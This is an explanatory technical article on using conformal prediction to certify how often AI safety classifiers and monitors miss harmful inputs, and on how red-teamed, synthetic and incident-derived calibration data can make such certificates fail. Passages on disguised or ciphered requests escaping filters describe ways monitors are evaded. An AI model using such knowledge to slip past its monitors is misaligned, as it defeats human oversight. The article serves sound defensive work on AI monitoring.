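# Certifying a safety classifier's miss rate with red-teamed, synthetic and incident-derived examples

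## How is a classifier's miss rate certified, and where do the unsafe examples come from?

A safety classifier is a program that checks an AI system's inputs or outputs and flags harmful ones. Companies that offer large language models run these classifiers alongside the model to block, for instance, requests for help making a chemical weapon. Every classifier misses some harmful items, so a developer who plans to rely on one wants an upper limit on the share of harmful inputs that get through. Conformal prediction, a group of statistical methods, can provide a provable limit from a few hundred labelled harmful examples or fewer. The proof requires these examples to resemble the harmful inputs that the classifier receives in use. Developers rarely have enough of those inputs, so they use attacks written by testers, text generated by language models or records of past incidents instead. Whether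 the limit holds for real harmful inputs then depends on where the examples came from.

A classifier's miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful requests it fails to flag. For example, a filter for requests about dangerous weapons might score each request and flag those that score at or above a threshold. If it receives 1,000 harmful requests and 80 score below the threshold, its miss rate is 8%. A miss-rate certificate does not limit the false-alarm rate, which is how often the filter flags harmless requests, such as a chemistry student's question.

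A classifier can sort inputs well and still give scores that are unreliable as probabilities, so 0.5 is not a dependable default threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports this problem in Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, which were among the strongest safety classifiers in its comparison. Fire alarms provide a simpler example. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) ran two public image detectors on the same photographs with a threshold of 0.5. One missed 17.3% of the images that showed fire or smoke, and the other missed 8.4%. Measuring these miss rates required labelled examples, because they can't be determined from the scores alone.

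### The calibration rule

The remedy is to let labelled harmful examples fix the threshold:

1. Gather n harmful examples that played no part in training the classifier. They form the calibration set.
2. Run the finished classifier on them and sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the highest tolerable miss rate, α, and compute k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, that is, α(n + 1) rounded down.
4. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold. If k is 0, flag every input.

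The rule uses only harmful examples, and its proof only requires counting ranks. Suppose that a new harmful input is exchangeable with the n calibration examples, meaning that the joint distribution of all n + 1 is the same in any order. If their scores are ranked from lowest to highest, with ties broken at random, the new input is equally likely to hold each of the n + 1 ranks. The classifier misses it only if its score is strictly below the k-th smallest calibration score. At most k − 1 calibration scores are then at or below the new score, so its rank is at most k. The chance of a miss is therefore at most k/(n + 1), which is at most α.

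With 199 calibration examples and a target of 5%, k is 0.05 × 200 = 10. The threshold is the tenth smallest score, so nine calibration examples fall below it. The filter then misses a new exchangeable request with probability at most 10/200, or 5%. The "+ 1" matters because a developer with 200 examples who allowed 5% of them to fall below the threshold would accept ten misses and use the eleventh smallest score. The chance of missing the next request would then be as high as 11/201, about 5.5%.

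A bad classifier can get the same certificate as a good one, but it will raise more false alarms. At a target miss rate of 5%, Sandireddy's detectors raised false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of harmless images. At a 1% target, this rose to between 6.7% and 21.9%, because some images of faint smoke or distant flames scored almost zero and the threshold had to be lowered to catch them.

Coarse scores cause a similar problem. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule in reverse to phishing emails, calibrating on legitimate mail to cap false alarms at 1%. The language model GPT-4o, asked for a phishing probability, returned only ten distinct values, which left few possible thresholds. The chosen threshold met the cap, with 0.1% false alarms, but the filter caught only 56.4% of the unwanted mail, too little to be useful. In a miss-rate certificate, equally coarse scores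 would cause needless false alarms.

### Conformal risk control and its forerunners

The rule is a special case of conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed for any bounded loss that can only shrink as a system becomes more cautious. If no single loss can exceed B, the method picks the least cautious setting at which

n/(n + 1) × (average calibration loss) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

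For the weapons filter, the loss is 1 when a harmful example scores below the threshold and 0 otherwise, so B is 1. If the filter misses m calibration examples, the condition becomes (m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, so m can be at most k − 1. The highest threshold that meets this limit is the k-th smallest score. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the unseen input as a miss.

The calibration set should contain only unsafe examples. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, applies conformal risk control to safe and unsafe actions together, so it limits the share of all actions that are both harmful and carried out. This is a reasonable quantity to limit, but when harm is rare, the guarantee is much weaker than a limit on the miss rate. If harmful requests make up 1% of traffic, a filter that flags nothing meets a 1% limit of this kind. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem,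 2026) calibrates on malicious conversations alone. Its method monitors a conversation turn by turn and ends it when a score crosses the threshold, and its theorem limits the share of attacks that succeed, however rare attacks are.

The argument is older than these names. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional Validity of Inductive Conformal Predictors*, showed how conformal methods can give a separate guarantee for each label, as calibrating on one class does for that class. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, applied this to warning systems in robotics, such as a car that should alert its driver in all but a fraction ε of dangerous situations. Most of their experiments needed only about 50 dangerous examples to set the alarm. A separate line of work came from hypothesis testing, where the Neyman-Pearson approach caps the more serious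 kind of error and then minimizes the other. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, turned that approach into a threshold rule for any scoring classifier. Their rule also takes the threshold from a sorted list of scores, but it chooses the position in the list more strictly.

### What a single calibration set can promise

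The reason for the stricter choice is that the 5% in the worked example is an average over the random draws of both the calibration set and the new input. A developer usually calibrates once, which fixes the threshold and therefore the filter's miss rate on the population the examples came from. This rate may well exceed 5%.

The filter's true miss rate varies from one calibration set to another, and its distribution is known exactly if the scores are continuous and the examples are independent draws from one distribution P, the distribution of the source examples. This is a stronger condition than exchangeability. For each example, the fraction of P that scores lower is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the classifier. The filter's miss rate on P is the k-th smallest of these n fractions, so it follows the distribution Beta(k, n + 1 − k). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal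 Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) derives the equivalent result for coverage, which is one minus the miss rate. With n = 199 and k = 10, the mean is 5% and the standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95/201), about 1.5 percentage points. Roughly 46% of calibration sets give a true miss rate above 5%, and one in twenty gives a rate above about 7.8%.

Luo and colleagues discuss who can accept a guarantee that holds only on average. An individual driver will have few collisions in a lifetime and has little reason to care whether the system's failures cluster, but a company with a large fleet has good reason to care. The operator of a safety classifier is in the company's position because it applies one threshold, lucky or unlucky, to all its traffic.

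The spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows, and 999 examples reduce it from 1.5 points to 0.7. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest that about 1,000 examples are enough for most purposes.

The other solution is Tong and colleagues' stricter choice of k. In a simulation with 1,000 data sets, they set the threshold so that the observed error was at most 5%, but the true error was also below 5% in only about half the data sets. Their rule limits the fraction of calibration sets in which the true error exceeds α to at most δ. For the weapons filter, this means using the largest k for which a binomial variable with n trials and success probability α falls below k with probability at most δ. With 199 examples and both α and δ at 5%, the threshold moves from the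 tenth smallest score to the fifth. The average miss rate drops to 2.5%, because the filter has to be stricter on average for us to be fairly sure that this particular threshold keeps the miss rate below 5%. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, implement both kinds of guarantee for monitoring language-model output. They recommend the high-probability kind when even one safety violation would be serious and calibration data are plentiful.

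The size of the calibration set also limits how low a miss rate it can certify. If α is below 1/(n + 1), then k is 0 and the rule flags everything. So 199 examples cannot certify a miss rate below 0.5%, a 1% target needs at least 99 examples, and a 0.1% target needs at least 999. The high-probability version needs more examples than the average version. When α and δ are both 5%, it needs at least 59, while the average version needs 19.

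*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets one of its thresholds at the lowest score among 100 known harmful records, the k = 1 case, and describes the result as a zero-miss guarantee on the observed data. By the rank argument, the next harmful record has a 1/101 chance, about 1%, of being missed, but only if the 100 records were not used in training.

Luo and colleagues prove that any rule using only the order of the scores must accept false alarms to guarantee a miss rate below the floor of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of unsafe examples. For a guaranteed miss rate of ε, the false-alarm rate is at least 1 − (n + 1)ε. A developer with 99 unsafe examples who insisted on a miss rate of 0.5% would have to flag at least half of all harmless inputs. Splitting the unsafe examples between training and calibration raises the floor. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*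 (2025), a method that can use all 25 recorded failures for calibration has a floor of 1/26, or 3.8%, while a rival that must train on some of them and calibrate on the remaining ten has a floor of 1/11, or 9.1%.

The certified miss rate is also an average over kinds of harmful input. Sandireddy's detectors missed more than 8% of the images that showed smoke without fire, but met the 5% target overall because they missed fewer of the easier images. *ReCIRC* (Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in medical images, where a single threshold overprotects easy cases and leaves hard ones well above the target. A weapons filter that misses 2% of blunt requests and 20% of disguised ones meets a 5% limit exactly if five requests in six are blunt, a proportion set by whoever assembled the calibration set.

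### Four sources of unsafe examples

The certificate applies to P, the distribution from which the unsafe test examples were drawn. The harmful inputs that a classifier receives in deployment, called deployment positives, have their own distribution, Q. P and Q are the same only under certain conditions. The developer has to argue that these conditions hold, and the argument depends on whether the test examples came from red-teaming, synthetic generation or past incidents.

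**Red-teaming** means attacking a system on purpose so that its developer can learn from the result. Schirmer and colleagues use a well-known dataset from the AI company Anthropic, which contains red-team members' conversations with a language model and a rating of how far each attack succeeded. Zhang and colleagues propose red-teaming as the natural way to meet the exchangeability assumption. A developer could hire red teams at random from a pool and let each attack the model as well as it can. Attackers may adapt freely within a conversation, since only whole conversations need to be exchangeable. The proposal is sound for the hired attackers, who are exchangeable with one another, but the certificate would cover real attackers only if they came from the same pool.

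**Synthetic generation** uses a language model to write the unsafe examples, and a developer can prompt one for thousands of harmful requests in an afternoon. The 100 records in *Beyond Red-Teaming* come from ToxiGen, a collection of hateful statements that a language model wrote. Automated attackers, like the one Zhang and colleagues use to test their method, fall between this source and the previous one. With 9,999 generated prompts, the floor drops to 0.01% and the Beta distribution has almost no spread. A larger set makes the estimate of the miss rate on P more precise, but it brings P no closer to Q. Synthetic sets can also cover the wrong subject. Bista and colleagues discarded one synthetic email collection after an audit showed that it tested mail software with malicious code and contained no phishing in the ordinary sense.

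**Curated incidents** are real harmful inputs that someone noticed, confirmed and filed, such as abuse reports, conversations from banned accounts and published collections of attacks. Bista and colleagues use two such collections, one of verified phishing emails and one of emails caught in honeypots, which are decoy accounts set up to attract attackers. Incident files record the acts of real perpetrators, but they are short. Tong and colleagues worked with a worldwide record of state-led mass killings that spans more than 50 years and contains 60 onsets among 6,365 observations. Their method sets aside half of the rare class for the threshold, which leaves 30 cases, too few for a 5% limit on the miss rate at their usual confidence. They end up suggesting a limit of 20% at 90% confidence.

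**Labelled deployment traffic**, a random sample of live inputs with expert labels, provides harmful examples from Q itself, at least as Q stood when the sample was taken. But it is the scarcest of the four sources, mainly because harmful inputs are rare. Bista and colleagues take 1% to 2% as a realistic share of phishing in an inbox, and at 1% a developer must label about 20,000 emails to find 199 harmful ones. Requests for help with weapons of mass destruction are presumably far rarer. If they made up one request in 10,000, finding 199 for calibration would take about two million labels, or more than 33,000 hours of reading at a minute each.

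The people labeling the examples would also need to judge them accurately. Schirmer and colleagues describe the ideal as a group of human experts who judge every output, and note that in practice a deployed monitor gets only an approximate signal from another model. For chemical or biological weapons, few people can tell a dangerous question from a textbook one, and their time is expensive. Labeling only what an existing filter has flagged would cost less, but the sample would then leave out the inputs that the filter missed.

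Privacy limits access further. Conversations with a language model contain medical, legal and personal matters, so providers restrict which employees may read them and how long the company stores them. Some business customers agree to a service only if the provider stores nothing. Their traffic still counts towards Q, but no sample will include it.

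## When can collected unsafe examples stand in for real harmful inputs?

A certificate can hold for real harmful inputs even when the calibration examples look quite different from them. The rank argument depends only on the examples' scores, so the danger is that real harmful inputs score lower than the collected ones. Three conditions rule this out, each weaker than the last.

### Three sufficient conditions

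The strongest condition is that the calibration examples and the harmful inputs in deployment are exchangeable as inputs. A random sample of last month's harmful requests meets this condition for this month's harmful requests if users haven't changed their behavior. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, makes this assumption for guardrails that block harmful actions before an AI agent carries them out.

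Exchangeable inputs give exchangeable scores only if the classifier runs the same way in calibration and in deployment. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) proves that the guarantee can fail if the configuration changes between the two. In its extreme example, every calibration score is 0 and every deployment score is 1. A developer who calibrates the full version of a classifier and then deploys a compressed one could lose the guarantee even with a perfect set of examples.

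The next condition is that the scores are exchangeable, even if the prompts are not. Suppose all the calibration prompts are in English, but half the real requests are in Spanish and otherwise similar. The guarantee still holds if the classifier gives every request the same score as its translation. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) makes the general point that any shift in the data affects a conformal guarantee through the distributions of the calibration and deployment scores.

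For a threshold t, let F_P(t) be the miss rate on source examples, meaning the share that score below t, and let F_Q(t) be the miss rate on deployment positives. If the calibration examples are independent draws with continuous scores, the chosen threshold's miss rate on P is a random number B with the Beta distribution described earlier. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) shows how a shift from P to Q changes this distribution. In terms of miss rates, the rate on Q is F_Q(F_P⁻¹(B)), which equals B when the two score distributions are the same.

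The weakest condition is that deployment positives (Q) tend to score at least as high as source examples (P), so that F_Q(t) ≤ F_P(t) for every t. If the new input is independent of the calibration set, the miss rate on Q is then at most F_P(T) for whatever threshold T the calibration rule picks, and the average of F_P(T) is at most α. The true miss rate may be well below the certified one, in which case the filter raises more false alarms than it needs to.

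In practice, the inequality has to hold only at thresholds the rule might produce. With 199 independent examples and a 5% target, the threshold almost always falls where F_P is between 1% and 11%, so the order of the higher scores doesn't matter.

Research on mislabelled data relies on the same ordering. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated an image classifier on labels from a single annotator, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of images. The prediction sets were meant to include the majority's label 90% of the time and included it about 93% of the time, because the label errors spread out the calibration scores and made the sets larger. But coverage fell in a simulation where the errors moved examples from the rarest class to the most common one.

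Einbinder and colleagues also prove that for any label noise, some way of scoring the examples makes coverage worse. Similarly, if P and Q differ at all, some set of inputs is more common in Q than in P, and a safety classifier that gives low scores to exactly those inputs will have a higher miss rate in deployment than on the collected examples. A developer therefore has to show that the two score conditions hold for a particular classifier, and retraining it can make them fail.

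### Which harmful inputs end up in the calibration set?

The harmful examples in incident files and labelled traffic are real, but they are only the ones that some process collected. Let r(x) be the probability that a harmful input x is collected. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) calls this quantity the propensity score. Its opening example is harmful content on social networks, where users report some profiles, but unreported profiles may also break the law.

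If q(x) is the probability of x among deployment positives and r̄ is the average of r over them, its probability among the collected examples is

p(x) = r(x) q(x) / r̄.

If r is the same for every harmful input, p equals q, and Teisseyre and colleagues note that the converse is also true. The score distributions can match under a weaker condition. Let R(s) be the average of r over the deployment positives that score s. The frequency of score s among the collected examples is proportional to R(s) times its frequency among the deployment positives, so the two score distributions are equal exactly when R(s) is the same at every score.

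For example, suppose users report 10% of harmful requests in English and 2% of those in Portuguese. English is then overrepresented fivefold relative to Portuguese, but if harmful requests in both languages have the same distribution of scores, R(s) is constant and the certificate holds. If R(s) falls as the score rises, hard cases are overrepresented and the certificate is conservative. If R(s) rises with the score, easy cases are overrepresented and the certificate can fail. A rising R(s) is plausible for incident reports, because people notice blatant abuse more readily and a classifier will usually give it a high score. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) describes a mechanism like this, where clearer positives are more likely to be labeled.

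If r is known and positive, a developer can correct for it by weighting each collected example by 1/r, as *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) does. An example with a one-in-ten chance of being collected then counts as ten harmful inputs. Weighting can't correct for inputs where r is 0, because no examples of them are collected. Suppose 4% of harmful requests use a cipher that no reviewer recognizes. The calibration set would be the same whether the filter caught all of these requests or none.

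Hasan (2026), in *CRC-Screen*, simulated the gap between collected examples and real harmful inputs for a program that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Hasan withheld the toxins of one biological family at a time, calibrated the screener on the rest to a 5% target miss rate, and then tested it on the withheld family. A screener that used only sequence similarity had to flag every harmless order to meet the target. One that added language models' ratings and a comparison of text descriptions missed none of the 138 toxins across ten families. This is encouraging, but the smallest family had only five toxins, and zero misses in five is compatible with a miss rate as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). The test also requires examples from the withheld family, so it can't be run for a kind of harm that nobody has collected.

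Generated examples don't fit the selection model, because nobody sampled them from deployment. A language model can write a harmful prompt that no user would ever send. Then p(x) is positive where q(x) is 0, which no choice of r can produce. The designer of a synthetic set also chooses its proportions. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is a benchmark for comparing moderation filters, and it has 100 harmful requests in each of 11 categories. In most categories, 30 of the 100 were synthetic. An uncensored language model wrote candidates, a second model cut them to 40, and the authors chose the final 30. Equal categories are sensible for comparing filters, but users don't send equal numbers of requests about privacy violations and biological weapons.

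For a set of generated prompts, the developer has to run the same classifier on those prompts and on real harmful inputs, then compare the score distributions directly to check whether F_Q is at or below F_P near the threshold. Red-team prompts usually need the same comparison. Prompts from automated attackers have the further problem of being tied to the model used to find them, so Waibl and colleagues left out attacks found by repeated optimization against a model.

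### The share of harmful inputs and the definition of harm

The ratio of unsafe to safe examples in the collected data doesn't affect the certificate, because the guarantee is conditional on the input being harmful. One in three of Hasan's examples is hazardous, compared with far fewer than one in a hundred real orders, but only the hazardous examples are used to set the threshold. The mix of harms within the unsafe examples does matter, as shown by the filter that caught blunt requests but missed disguised ones.

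Other quantities depend on the ratio. Bista and colleagues consider a security team that handles 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. A filter with a 1% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate would catch 450 phishing emails a day, but it would also send about 500 legitimate emails to analysts. Guarantees about the share of accepted items that are correct can also fail. In *Available Guardrails* (2026), this share fell to 75% when requests outside a system's scope rose to 30% of traffic. Reweighting with the exact proportions restored it to 93.5%, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests.

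P and Q can also differ in what counts as harmful, which is easier to overlook. Q contains the deployment inputs that the operator's policy treats as harmful, while P contains the inputs that the collectors labelled as harmful. Waibl and colleagues excluded borderline requests from their benchmark. They also counted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) whether or not they would work, and they didn't check whether harmful answers were factually correct. If a policy covers borderline requests, a calibration set built this way would lack many of the requests most likely to score low. If the policy covers only instructions that would help an attacker, the set would contain many items that the policy doesn't cover.

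Context can also decide whether an action is harmful. Ray built 123 pairs of examples in which both examples had the same agent action and instruction. In one, the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from untrusted text that a tool had returned, which makes it a possible attack. A 7-billion-parameter judge model scored the unauthorized action higher in about 97% of pairs, while a 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 56%, close to chance. Labellers who saw only the action and the instruction couldn't have told the two examples apart, so their labels would define a different Q from the one the operator cares about.

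Noonan (2026) points out in *The Exceedance Design Effect* that the overall error rate of the labels doesn't reveal how far the threshold is off. Harmless requests that slip into the calibration set usually score low and pull the threshold down, which makes the filter more cautious. If labelers mistake well-disguised harmful requests for harmless ones, the hard cases disappear from the set and the threshold ends up too high. Two sets with the same number of labeling errors can therefore produce thresholds that are off in opposite directions.

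### A thousand prompts from twenty seeds

Dependence among the examples can also undermine a certificate. A developer who needs many synthetic prompts often writes a few seed prompts and has a language model produce variants. Suppose 1,000 harmful prompts come from 20 seeds, with 50 variants each, and the seeds are independent draws from the population of real requests, so that P and Q match. If all the variants of a seed get nearly the same score, the set contains about as much information as 20 prompts.

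Ramos and colleagues derive the exact distribution of the miss rate for the extreme case where all variants of a seed score identically. With b seeds and m variants of each, it is Beta(⌈k/m⌉, b + 1 − ⌈k/m⌉), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. At a 5% target, k is 50, so the threshold is the score of the lowest-scoring seed and the distribution is Beta(1, 20). The average miss rate is 4.8%, but one calibration set in twenty gives a rate above 13.9%. With 1,000 independent prompts, one set in twenty gives a rate above about 6.2%.

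At a 6% target, even the average miss rate is too high. Here k is 60, and the sixtieth smallest score belongs to the second-lowest seed. A new request scores below that seed with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. The rank proof doesn't apply because the 1,000 prompts come in families of 50 and the new request belongs to none of them, so it is not exchangeable with them.

Real variants are less alike, and Noonan provides a formula for the cases in between. For families of equal size m, the effective sample size is

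n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between whether one variant falls below the threshold and whether another variant of the same seed does. For the 1,000 prompts, the effective size is 20 if ρ is 1, 39 if ρ is 0.5 and 169 if ρ is 0.1. The formula approximates the spread of the miss rate when there are many families, so with only 20 it is a rough guide.

The correlation between scores can understate how often related examples fall on the same side of a threshold. Noonan scored 11,873 questions grouped by the paragraph they referred to, and found almost no correlation between scores within a paragraph. When Noonan split the questions at the 90th percentile of the scores, the correlation was 0.064, clearly more than chance would produce. The effective sample size also changes with the threshold. In another experiment, about 1,000 sentences drawn as whole documents were equivalent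 to 217 independent sentences for estimating the median score and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

Unequal family sizes reduce the effective sample size further. In Noonan's extension of the formula, m becomes the average size of the family a randomly chosen prompt belongs to, so large families count for more. If one seed produced 525 of the 1,000 prompts and the other 19 produced 25 each, this average would be 287.5. If all prompts within a family had the same score, the effective sample size would drop to about 3.5.

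Such families arise in Waibl and colleagues' jailbreak collection. Its 6,406 prompts come from 720 base requests, 620 of them harmful, which the researchers disguised with 13 techniques. Variants of one request share a topic, and prompts made with one technique share a disguise. If a classifier reacts mainly to the disguise, the effective number of examples could be closer to 13 than to 620.

The simplest remedy is to calibrate on one randomly chosen variant per seed. This restores the rank proof, but with 20 seeds the lowest miss rate it can certify is 1/21, or 4.8%. Hierarchical conformal methods use all the variants. According to *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026), they assume only that groups are exchangeable with one another and that members are exchangeable within each group. The real requests would still have to behave like members of a new group from the same population.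 If a seed's variants score alike, writing new seeds adds much more information than generating more variants.

### Where each source is most likely to fail

| Source | How an example gets into the set | Condition most likely to break |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Testers write attacks and often keep the ones that succeed | Exchangeable inputs, because testers differ from real attackers in skill, aims and effort |
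| Synthetic generation | A language model writes prompts from instructions or seeds, and a filter keeps the clearly harmful ones | Scores at least as high in deployment, if real requests are less explicit; also independence, if there are few seeds |
| Curated incidents | Someone notices a harmful input, reports it and confirms it | Equal average r at every score, because obvious cases are easier to notice; r is 0 for harms that nobody recognizes |
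| Labelled deployment traffic | Experts label a random sample of live inputs | Exchangeable inputs, if behavior changes after the sampling or some customers' traffic is off limits; also a shared definition of harm, if experts misjudge hard cases |

### Why checking the conditions takes real harmful inputs

Testing on a held-out part of the collected set doesn't show whether the set represents real harmful inputs. A random split makes the two parts exchangeable, so the held-out part will show roughly the target miss rate whatever real harmful inputs are like. Noonan describes a language-processing system with a coverage target of 95%. Average coverage was 95.0% over 200 random re-splits of its pooled data, but coverage on the original test set was 90.6%. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) likewise found that certified rules exceeded their limit in only 2 of 3,000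 runs on real data under random splits. Its proposed safeguard for grouped data has no formal guarantee for groups absent from calibration.

Unlabelled traffic is plentiful but contains little information about rare harms. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests include 100 harmful ones. If ten of these started to score below the threshold, the miss rate would rise by ten percentage points, but the share of all traffic below the threshold would rise by only 0.001 percentage points. Ordinary changes in harmless traffic would hide this increase. *Available Guardrails* notes that if the inputs stay the same and only their correct labels change, comparing old and new inputs provides no signal for a correction.

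Teisseyre and colleagues offer a statistical test of whether r is constant. It compares the collected positives with all positives. Because the full set of positives is unknown, the test assumes that the share of positives in the data is known and completes the set with the unlabelled inputs that a model rates most likely to be positive. For a safety filter, this leaves out the harmful inputs that look harmless, which are the ones that determine the miss rate.

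A construction by Noonan, adapted here to miss rates, shows that the collected scores alone can't tell us whether the miss rate on collected examples matches the one in deployment. Suppose the collected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that a threshold of 0.05 misses 5% of the collected examples. If the chance of collection, r, is constant, the filter also misses 5% of harmful inputs in deployment. But if low scores are more common in deployment, with density 1.9 − 1.8s at score s, and r is 0.1 divided by this density, the collected scores are still spread evenly while the true miss rate is 9.3%. If high scores are more common instead, with density 0.1 + 1.8s and r again 0.1 divided by the density, the collected scores are the same but the true miss rate is 0.7%.

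Noonan lists three kinds of information that could help: known collection probabilities, a limit on how much they vary, or an independent, unfiltered sample of real harmful inputs. The first two depend on how often low-scoring harmful requests go uncollected. Measuring that requires finding some of those requests in real traffic.

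## How far, and in which direction, does a mismatch move the certified rate?

For a fixed threshold, the error that a mismatch causes comes down to one subtraction. A filter with threshold τ misses a share F_P(τ) of the source examples and a share F_Q(τ) of the deployment positives, so the certified rate is off by

F_Q(τ) − F_P(τ).

A positive difference means that more harmful inputs get through than the developer certified, while a negative one means that the filter is stricter than necessary and raises extra false alarms. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) measures error by the absolute value of this difference. That suits forecasting, where overly wide and overly narrow intervals are both unwelcome. For a safety filter the sign matters, because only a positive difference means that extra harmful inputs get through.

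The threshold comes from a random calibration set, so call it T. If a new harmful input is independent of that set, the filter misses it with a probability equal to the average of F_Q(T), which splits in two:

average of F_Q(T) = average of F_P(T) + average of [F_Q(T) − F_P(T)].

The rank argument keeps the first term at or below α, but it puts no limit on the second.

### An example with normal scores

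Suppose the scores of the source examples follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. With a 5% target and plenty of examples, the threshold settles at the fifth percentile, 2 − 1.645 = 0.355. Suppose also that the scores of real harmful requests have the same spread but a different mean. If their mean is 2.5, the filter misses only 1.6% of them. If it is 1.5, the filter misses 12.6%, and if it is 1, about 26%. Lowering the mean by half a standard deviation therefore adds 7.6 percentage points to the miss rate, while raising it by the same amount removes only 3.4.

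A stricter target makes the error smaller in percentage points but larger relative to the target. At a 1% target, the threshold drops to −0.326, and the true miss rate is 3.4% for a deployment mean of 1.5 and 9.2% for a mean of 1. These rates are 3.4 and 9.2 times the target, compared with 2.5 and 5.2 times at the 5% target.

The average score is a poor guide to the direction of the error. Suppose most real requests are blunt and score high, but a skilled minority score very low, so that deployment scores have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2. Real requests then score higher on average than the source examples, yet the filter misses 14.2% of them at the 0.355 threshold. The two distribution functions cross at a score of 1.5, so the certificate understates the miss rate at thresholds below 1.5 and overstates it at thresholds above. A developer who compared only the means would get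 the direction of the error wrong at any target miss rate below about 31%.

### Why more source examples don't help

Adding more examples of the same kind does not correct this error. With 199 source examples and a deployment mean of 1.5, the miss rate on Q is centred near 12.6% across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, twice that on P. With 9,999 examples, the standard deviation on Q falls to about 0.4 points, but the miss rate is still centred near 12.6%.

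A filter calibrated on a small set may still meet its target by chance. With 59 examples, about 7% of calibration sets would contain enough low scores to bring the threshold down to where the filter misses no more than 5% of deployment positives. With 199 examples, fewer than 0.2% of sets would, so the filter would almost certainly miss more than 5%.

Tong and colleagues' stricter rule only partly protects against this mismatch. With 199 examples, it halves the average miss rate on source examples to 2.5%, but the miss rate on deployment positives with a mean of 1.5 is still about 7%.

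### An additive limit on the error

The threshold could land anywhere, so a simple way to limit the error is to take the worst case over all thresholds. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which applies conformal risk control to language-model reasoning, uses the one-sided version:

F_Q(t) ≤ F_P(t) + d for every t, where d is the largest value of F_Q − F_P at any threshold.

The miss rate in deployment, averaged over calibration sets, is then at most α + d. As the paper points out, the rate for a particular calibration set can exceed this bound.

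If the sign is ignored, the largest gap between the two distribution functions is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. It can't exceed the total variation distance between the score distributions, because "the score is below t" is one kind of event and total variation takes the largest difference over all events. The total variation between the scores, in turn, can't exceed the total variation between the inputs, as long as the same classifier scores both. Any event defined by the score is also an event defined by the input. This gives a chain:

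error ≤ largest one-sided gap ≤ Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance ≤ total variation of scores ≤ total variation of inputs.

Each step can lose a great deal. In the earlier example of English source prompts and half-Spanish traffic, the total variation between the inputs is at least 0.5, yet the error is zero. The normal example shows how much the middle steps can lose:

| Deployment scores (mean, standard deviation) | True miss rate at τ = 0.355 | 5% + largest one-sided gap | 5% + total variation of scores |
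|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 1 | 1.6% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| 1.5, 1 | 12.6% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| 1.0, 1 | 26.0% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| 2.5, 2 | 14.2% | 14.2% | 39.0% |

Total variation gives the same ceiling for deployment means of 2.5 and 1.5, although the first shift lowers the filter's miss rate and the second more than doubles it. It also ignores where the scores move, as Xu and colleagues object. Suppose a filter has a threshold of 0.3 and 20% of harmful requests move away from a score of 0.8. The total variation is 0.2 whether they move to 0.99 or to 0.01, but the miss rate stays the same in the first case and rises by 20 points in the second.

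The second case also shows that α plus the total variation distance is the tightest possible bound without more knowledge of the shift. For a given threshold, some deployment distribution within that distance reaches the bound, because all the shifted probability could move from above the threshold to below it. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) derives worst cases of this kind for a broader family of distances that includes total variation.

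Xu and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance, which for scores is the area between the two distribution functions. They use it to guide the training of a model, and it may well suit that purpose better than total variation because it changes smoothly as scores move. Their bound on the error is √(2LW), where W is the distance and L is the highest value of the source score density. In the normal example with a deployment mean of 1.5, W is 0.5 and L is about 0.4, so the bound is 63 points, which is looser than the 20 points from total variation.

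### What Barber and colleagues proved

Safety papers usually take the additive limit from *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022). Its theorem covers a more general case than two fixed distributions, because it makes no assumption about how the n calibration examples and the new one relate to each other. They may drift over time or depend on one another.

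The proof swaps examples. Write S for the list of n + 1 scores and Sⁱ for the same list after the new score and the i-th calibration score have traded places. Under exchangeability every swap leaves the distribution of the list unchanged, and the new score is equally likely to hold any rank. If a swap does change the distribution, the probability of any event changes by at most the total variation between S and Sⁱ. Averaging over the swaps gives

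miss rate ≤ α + [TV(S, S¹) + … + TV(S, Sⁿ)] / (n + 1).

The full theorem also lets the user give less weight to calibration examples that seem less trustworthy, and *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends it to losses other than a simple miss.

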